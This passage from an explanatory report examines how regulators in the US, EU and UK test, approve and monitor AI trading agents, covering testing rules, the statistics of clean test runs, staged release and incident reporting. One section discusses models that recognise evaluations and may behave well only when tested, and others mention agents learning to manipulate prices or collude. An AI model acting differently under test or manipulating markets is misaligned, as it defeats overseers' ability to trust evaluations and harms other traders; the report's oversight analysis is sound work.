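The stranger who received the tokens might have to return them. Someone who receives money by mistake usually does, even if the sender was careless, because the law aims to prevent recipients from keeping a windfall. A court would still have to decide what counts as a mistake when a program chose the amount. It could reasonably look at the bot's goal or at what its owner would have allowed, and $250,000 was far more than a small tip or a sensible gift. Even if the stranger had to return the tokens, recovering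 them could be difficult, since nobody can simply reverse a blockchain transfer and the recipient can sell the tokens within minutes.

Priya has no such claim, because the people who sold her the drug company's shares gave her what her agent ordered, at the market price. So an agent's mistaken gift may be legally easier to undo than its mistaken purchase, even though the purchase went through a regulated broker.

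### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and other members of Congress wrote to the SEC about agents like these, asking 13 questions and requesting answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). In some of the questions, they asked whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, given anyone formal approval or relief from its rules, or analysed how well particular models can comply with securities law. Others concerned risks to the market, including herding and agents that act on false rumours or on instructions hidden in what they read.

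The questions about responsibility matter most for Priya. The members of Congress ask what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. Section 29(a) suggests that using an outside agent can't remove duties the broker has anyway. But a duty that depends on a recommendation never arises if the broker can show that it didn't make one. The SEC could remove much of the uncertainty by explaining when an agent's output counts as a recommendation.

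Another question is whether the SEC has required or recommended any of several possible safeguards. Robinhood's separate account already served as a kind of funding limit. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped Priya, because her orders were for $100. Mandatory approvals would have saved most of her money, as would a limit on how much of the account could go into one stock. Transaction logs wouldn't have prevented the loss, but she would need them to prove what she had asked for.

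The letter also encourages the SEC to revisit the issues in a rule it proposed in 2023 and withdrew in June 2025. That rule concerned conflicts of interest, such as a broker's software steering customers towards trades that make the broker money. It would be a reasonable response to an agent that trades too often because its broker profits from trading, but it would do little about an honest misunderstanding like the one that cost Priya $31,200.

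### The CFTC's forum

Robinhood plans to let agents trade futures and event contracts, which are bets on things like elections. The CFTC regulates futures and many event contracts. In September it announced a series of public forums, and it held the first on 28 October 2026. One of the two panels was to discuss whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for people. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the agenda didn't propose a new rule.

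CFTC chair Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes ether (locks it up to help run the Ethereum network) and spends the rewards on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he asked whether the developer should register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades. Selig said current rules assume that regulators can identify each market participant and its role. He also said agents might give small traders the kind of risk management that only institutions have now. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for ideas.

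Robinhood can easily identify the customer behind an agent because it checks the identity of every account holder. It is much harder to identify who is behind an agent that holds its own crypto wallet and trades without a broker. A rule requiring someone to register or vouch for such an agent before it could trade on a regulated exchange would help, but it wouldn't cover trading elsewhere.

Requiring developers to register is a more difficult idea. It makes sense for a company that sells a trading agent, because it knows what customers will use the agent for and can test it for that purpose. It makes less sense for the developer of a general-purpose model that somebody has connected to a refrigerator. The CFTC could require registration only from companies that offer a model for trading or build the software that lets it trade. The refrigerator's manufacturer would then have to register if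 it built in the staking feature, but not if the owner added it.

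## What regulators can find out before an agent trades

A regulator would learn from registration who is behind an agent, but not how the agent will trade. In the EU and the US, firms test trading agents, and regulators don't examine and approve each one before release. Regulators learn about the testing mostly from the firms' own records.

### The tests EU firms must run

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which fills in the details of MiFID II, sets the EU's testing rules for trading firms. The rules took effect in 2018, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. They cover programs that send orders to the market, but exempt those that only pick investments and leave a person to place the orders.

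Before releasing a program or substantially updating it, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. Its methods must ensure that the program "does not behave in an unintended manner", doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when the market is under stress. The firm may use a test environment from an exchange or a supplier, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release.

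No firm can test everything a complicated program might do, so no firm can satisfy the ban on unintended behaviour if it is read literally. Regulators probably look for sensible testing instead, just as the FCA judged Citigroup's controls by a standard of reasonable care.

The firm must also run a conformance test, which checks that the program works properly with the exchange's systems but not whether its trading decisions are good. For example, if an exchange sends prices in pence and an agent reads them as pounds, the agent would offer £2,000 for a share worth £20. The test should catch this error.

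When the program goes live, it has to stay within limits the firm set in advance. These cover how many products it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and how many markets it uses. For example, a firm might let a new agent trade the shares of five companies on one exchange, with no order above €10,000.

Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the peak number of messages and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. This tests the systems' capacity much more than the agent's judgement, so an agent that sells at any price when buyers disappear could easily pass.

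The stress test is part of a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk managers write a report on its programs, controls and compliance, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any weaknesses it finds. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once. This can't reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to decide what to do with whatever the agent has bought.

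Some of the rules deal with unexpected behavior that testing misses. The trading system must shut off after a strategy repeats a set number of times, and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms also need alerts that help staff spot unanticipated trading within five seconds. Knight's router made about 7,400 trades every five seconds, but a well-chosen limit on repetition could have stopped it almost at once.

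### What a regulator sees

MiFID II lets national regulators ask a firm for details of its strategies, limits and tests. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes a similar exercise with ten firms that trade their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Some tested their algorithms in invented scenarios, some in past periods of market stress, and some in both. The weaker firms didn't seem to have considered many kinds of market. Firms that used another company's algorithm relied on that company's simulations, and some didn't have a good understanding of how it had developed the algorithm.

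The most worrying finding is that some firms concentrated on whether a program worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only after the program had started trading. An agent that had learned to manipulate prices could do well in tests of whether it worked, because it would be operating efficiently. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the agency followed up with two of the firms using attestations, formal statements that a firm has dealt with a problem or will do so.

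A regulator can learn a lot from such a review about how carefully a firm tests, but much less about what any particular agent will do, because the firm both designed the tests and wrote the account of them.

### Agents that keep learning

The EU rules don't mention AI, but ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how they apply to it. Firms must retest after a material change, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. If an agent retrains every week and each time buys 1 percent more than before, each change looks minor, but after a year the agent is buying 68 percent more.

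ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This is hard when a strategy consists of millions of numbers, but a firm can change one input at a time to see how the agent responds. It might report, for instance, that the agent sells faster when prices become more volatile. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading, though the EU reviews the list every year.

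Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that checking a model once and then at intervals makes sense only if it behaves consistently between checks. They imagine a hedge fund whose model retrains every month and uses another company's software to turn news stories into numbers. If the supplier upgrades that software, the fund's trading can change without setting off an alarm, because no single component is broken. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

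Aldridge and Krawciw's main proposal for detecting whether an agent has changed since it was approved is to measure how strongly its decisions vary with the costs it faces, and to compare this with the level when it was approved. Anyone with a record of the costs and decisions can calculate an upper limit for the measure, and anyone who can also rerun the decisions on chosen inputs can calculate it exactly without looking inside the model. This would suit a regulator quite well, since the firm wouldn't have to reveal its secrets. But they have tried the method only on synthetic data, and a change in the measure would show that the agent had changed but not whether it had become dangerous.

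The UK is also applying its existing rules to AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but struggled to work out how the existing ones applied. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. A month later, its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects of firms that use AI agents. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) says firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks in real time. The FCA also plans to keep assessing agent-based services as the services change, which suits a learning agent better than a single inspection would.

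### The fight over source code

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, for the futures markets. It would have required many firms to test their algorithms and keep a complete record of their source code, the instructions that programmers write. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected the code without a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court.

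Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and that if the government held copies, a departing official or a hacker might steal them. The worry about hackers was believable in 2015, when the US government discovered that hackers had taken records on more than 20 million people from its personnel agency. Another objection, on principle, was that officials shouldn't be able to demand private property without giving its owner a chance to contest the demand.

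In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a special request that its commissioners had approved. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against it because it still let the agency avoid the subpoena process. He became chair the following year, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 without a final vote.

Three broad principles for exchanges replaced it that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading, must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. These principles are flexible and don't threaten anyone's secrets, but the CFTC learns almost nothing from them about an agent before it trades. The Market Access Rule, the SEC's equivalent for shares, has the same limitation because it concerns a broker's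 controls.

The CFTC probably would not have learned much from the code anyway. After an accident like Knight's, investigators can search the code for the cause because they know what went wrong. Before an accident, they would have to read an enormous program without knowing what to look for. A learning agent's code describes how it was meant to learn, but its strategy is in the numbers that training produced.

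A few facts about an agent might be more useful to a regulator than its whole program. The regulator could ask what reward the agent learned from, what kind of market it trained in, which tests it failed and what has changed since. A regulator who knew that the reward included a contract tied to a closing price, for example, would have good reason to look for manipulation. These facts are also less useful to a thief than the whole program.

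CFTC chair Michael Selig has indicated that the agency may soon write new rules on AI in trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The agency is already meeting companies that want to build AI models into trading software.

### Replaying the past and simulating the market

The simplest way to test an agent is to replay recorded prices and orders and see what it would have done. The data are real and include unusual days, and a firm can run years of trading overnight, but the recorded traders can't react to the agent.

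Suppose an agent with 50,000 shares to sell is tested on a replay of a recorded trading day, in which a new buyer bids $20 for 2,000 shares every minute. In the replay, the agent sells all its shares at $20 in 25 minutes. In a real market, other traders would notice the steady selling and lower their bids, so the last shares might fetch $19.50. Replay can also hide manipulation, because the recorded traders don't react if the agent places a large false order to frighten them.

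A simulated market solves this problem by filling the order book with other programs that respond to the agent. The experiments in which agents learned to move a benchmark depended on such a market. But somebody has to write the other programs, and if they always come back to buy after a price fall, the simulation will never show what the agent does when buyers stay away.

A careful tester would use both historical replays and simulations. Replaying the crash of 6 May 2010 can show how an agent performs with late prices and an emptying order book, while a simulation can show whether the agent's own selling would make a crash worse. It also helps to run several simulations with different assumptions about the other traders. If an agent manipulates prices in all of them, it would probably do so in the real market too. If it does so in only one, the tester needs to find out whether that simulation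 is more realistic than the others.

### Three thousand days without a failure

Suppose an agent trades for 3,000 independent simulated days and never does anything seriously wrong. If its chance of failing on any one day is p, the chance of a clean record like this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Even an agent that fails one day in a thousand would manage it about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

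The tester can be 95 percent confident that the daily failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

A rate of 0.1 percent a day sounds small, but there are about 250 trading days in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

After 3,000 perfect days, regulators still can't rule out a 22 percent chance that the agent will have at least one serious failure in its first year, though it may be much safer than that. Ruling out a chance above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 75,000 perfect days, or 300 years of trading. No exchange has electronic records going back that far, so most of those days would have to be simulated.

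Testers can do better by concentrating on difficult days, as some firms in the FCA's review did. Suppose one trading day in a hundred is very turbulent, and the agent is dangerous only on those days. If it gets through 3,000 simulated turbulent days without a failure, its failure rate on such days is at most about 0.1 percent. A normal year has two or three of them, so the chance of a failure in that year is at most about 0.25 percent.

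However, the rule of three requires the test days to be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 days by slightly altering the same 30 crises, the agent has faced closer to 30 situations, and the rule then allows a failure rate of up to 10 percent per situation. The tester also needs new days after a failure is fixed. A clean run on the old days doesn't count, because the programmer has adjusted the agent to suit them.

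The calculation also assumes that live trading days will be like the test days, which is false when a new kind of situation arises. From September 2011, Switzerland's central bank stopped the euro from falling below 1.20 Swiss francs. A firm could have tested a currency agent on all of the roughly 870 trading days that followed without seeing it fail. On 15 January 2015 the bank ended the policy without warning, and within minutes the euro had fallen by more than a fifth before partly recovering. Because every test day fell under the policy, even good results would not have shown how the agent would trade on the day it ended.

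Simulating a single day on which the policy ended would have shown whether the agent kept buying euros as their price fell, which a million more days under the same policy could not show. Somebody had to think of testing this, but that wasn't very hard, since central banks have abandoned such policies before. A regulator should therefore ask which situations a firm has tested and why it chose them, as well as how many days it simulated.

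Other traders can also create new situations on purpose. Someone who has worked out how an agent responds to a false headline can publish one, so a failure rate measured on randomly chosen days is a poor guide to how often the agent would fail under attack.

### What a checker can prove

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, limits what a regulator can learn by analysing the program itself instead of using statistics. It states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can always decide correctly whether a program behaves that way.

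No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever offer a share for one cent. If such a checker existed, it could be used to determine whether any search will ever end. Someone could take an unrelated program that searches for a number with a particular property and add an instruction to offer a share for one cent when the search finishes. The new program would make the offer only if the search ended, so checking for the offer would show whether the search ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

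The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving things about a particular program. A regulator can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any agent that gets this result. Some safe agents would fail, and their programmers would have to rewrite them to be easier to check.

It is easier still to put a small program between the agent and the market. Suppose the program refuses any new buy order that would bring the shares the agent holds, plus those in its unfilled buy orders, to more than 10,000. The agent starts with no shares, and no accepted order can take the total above 10,000, so the agent can never hold more than that. This proof works for any agent, including one that nobody understands. The EU rules similarly require firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

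A proof like this covers only rules that can be stated exactly, such as "never hold more than 10,000 shares." "Never manipulate the market" is hard to state exactly because manipulation depends on how other people react and sometimes on why the agent placed an order. The proof also assumes that the gatekeeper is running and has the right figures. Knight's eighth server didn't have the new code, so proving that code correct would not have made the server any safer.

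### Agents that suspect a test

Tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't, because the company had programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model may be able to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

Some models have said during evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because the tester can't be sure that a model would have done the same if it had thought the situation was real. It doesn't prove that the suspicion made the models behave better.

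If a regulator gives an agent 3,000 chances to trade on an inside tip and it refuses every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would trade on fewer than about 0.1% of such tips. That estimate doesn't extend to real companies if the agent refused because it noticed that the company in the test was invented.

Testers can make their scenarios more convincing by using real company names, live prices and routine office emails. They can also keep some scenarios secret so that suppliers can't train their models on them. Neither precaution is certain to work against a model that is good at spotting tests. An agent trading a small amount of real money is at least in a real situation.

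### Releasing an agent in stages

The EU's limits on new programs are already a kind of staged release. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and it praised firms that began with small pilot trades and examined each one closely. A regulator could go further and require an agent to trade for a while with $100,000, then $1 million, then $10 million.

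Raising an agent's capital in stages wouldn't reveal much about rare failures. After 60 clean days at one stage, the rule of three still allows a daily failure rate of up to about 5 percent. The main benefit is that the first surprise costs at most $100,000, as long as the agent can't borrow or make other trades that could lose more than its capital. The drawback is that a good agent earns less while its capital is limited.

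An agent can also be harmless only because it has little money to trade. With $100,000 it may be unable to move a closing price, so it might start manipulating prices only at the $10 million stage. Each increase in capital is therefore partly a new test, and people should watch the agent closely again after every one.

A company with many customers can learn about an agent faster by releasing it to some of them first. If 100 customers use it for 30 days, the company has 3,000 days of trading to study. That is enough to estimate how often the agent misreads instructions, a mistake that affects customers one at a time. But all of that trading happens in the same 30 days of market conditions, so the company learns very little about an event that would make every copy fail together.

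### Trials under supervision

In the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, firms try out AI systems in real markets with help from the regulator. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms. The second group, which the FCA (2026) announced in April, has eight members, including Barclays and UBS. They are testing systems for uses such as making payments, detecting money laundering and supporting people with their investments. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials involve real customers in a controlled setting. None of the uses the FCA named involves an agent that trades in the market by itself.

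A regulator that watches a trial can see what a self-assessment leaves out, such as whether customers understand what they have agreed to and whether staff notice when something goes wrong. Other firms can benefit too, because the FCA's October guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), draws some of its examples from the scheme. The evaluation isn't due until early 2027, so it is too soon to tell how many problems the trials have caught.

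The scheme takes a lot of expert time for each firm, and it couldn't cover every new agent. Firms also have to apply, and the ones that most need watching are unlikely to do so, so a trial can't replace inspections. If real customers take part, someone should promise before the trial starts to cover their losses.

Japan has tried something similar with robots. Boddington and colleagues summarise an article by the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who thinks the unpredictability of robots threatens the law's reliance on reasonable foreseeability. Pagallo suggests handling this partly through rules about how the law should develop, and examines Japan's special zones for testing robots as an example. In 2003 the government approved the first zone, in Fukuoka, where researchers could try out walking robots on public streets. Officials could see what went wrong before deciding on rules for the whole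 country.

A zone like this can make a previously unforeseeable accident foreseeable. Once a robot has tripped over a pushchair in Fukuoka, a manufacturer elsewhere can hardly claim that nobody could have expected such an accident. The same would apply if a trading agent misbehaved in a public trial and the organisers published what happened.

Trading is much harder to confine to a test zone than robots are. A robot in Fukuoka can bump into only the people on its street, whereas an order on a public exchange can affect prices for everyone. A zone for trading agents would probably have to be a separate exchange where everyone had agreed to take part and nobody could stake very much. Regulators could use it to see how agents from different firms behave together, including whether they herd or learn to collude, which no firm can find out by testing its own agent. However, it would be expensive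 to run, and traders might be less careful there than with their main accounts.

### Approval after every change

Since an agent can change after its tests, a regulator could require new approval each time it does. Under the EU rules, someone in the firm must review any material change to its live trading systems, and the firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. Approval from the regulator would add an outside opinion and might catch problems the firm missed.

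Requiring a regulator to approve every change would mean about 250 approvals a year for an agent that retrains every night. The regulator would either delay the changes or start approving them without proper review. The requirement could also delay a firm in fixing a dangerous fault. If an approved agent later caused a crash, the firm could point to the regulator's approval, which would make it harder to hold the firm accountable.

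It might be better to approve the range within which an agent may change. After each night's training, the firm would automatically run the new version through a fixed set of situations and compare its orders with those of the approved version. If the orders were close enough, the agent could trade in the morning; otherwise, a person would have to review it. The firm would have to use the approved version for comparison each time, because an agent that moves 1 percent away from the previous day's version every day will soon be far from the one people tested.

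This works only if the firm knows that something has changed. Reed and colleagues point out that companies in the supply chain may withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's. A firm could insist on a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before any upgrade. Retail customers lack the bargaining power to do this, so their broker would have to do it for them.

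### Reports of things that went wrong

Even at careful firms, some surprises will appear only in live trading. A firm that reports such an incident can warn other firms before they have a similar one. If Knight had told other brokers in October 2011 how it came to trade on test data, some might have checked their systems for the same weakness.

The European Commission regulation requires firms to report serious security breaches to the regulator. Since 2025, a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required financial firms to report major technology incidents. An agent that learns to trade in a harmful way may not trigger either requirement, because there has been no security breach or technical failure.

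The most useful reports would probably be about near misses, when a control stopped an agent just in time. Near misses are more common than disasters and less embarrassing for firms. Reports also cost less than live trials or new approvals. Their main drawback for a firm is that, like its monitoring records, they can be used as evidence against it. A firm that expects this will report as little as possible.

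Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and a pilot who does so can often avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A similar system for trading agents could remove names and trading secrets from reports and then publish what happened. It shouldn't protect a firm that had caused serious harm or ignored an earlier report about the same fault, but it would give other firms a good reason to report an agent's strange orders soon after discovering them.
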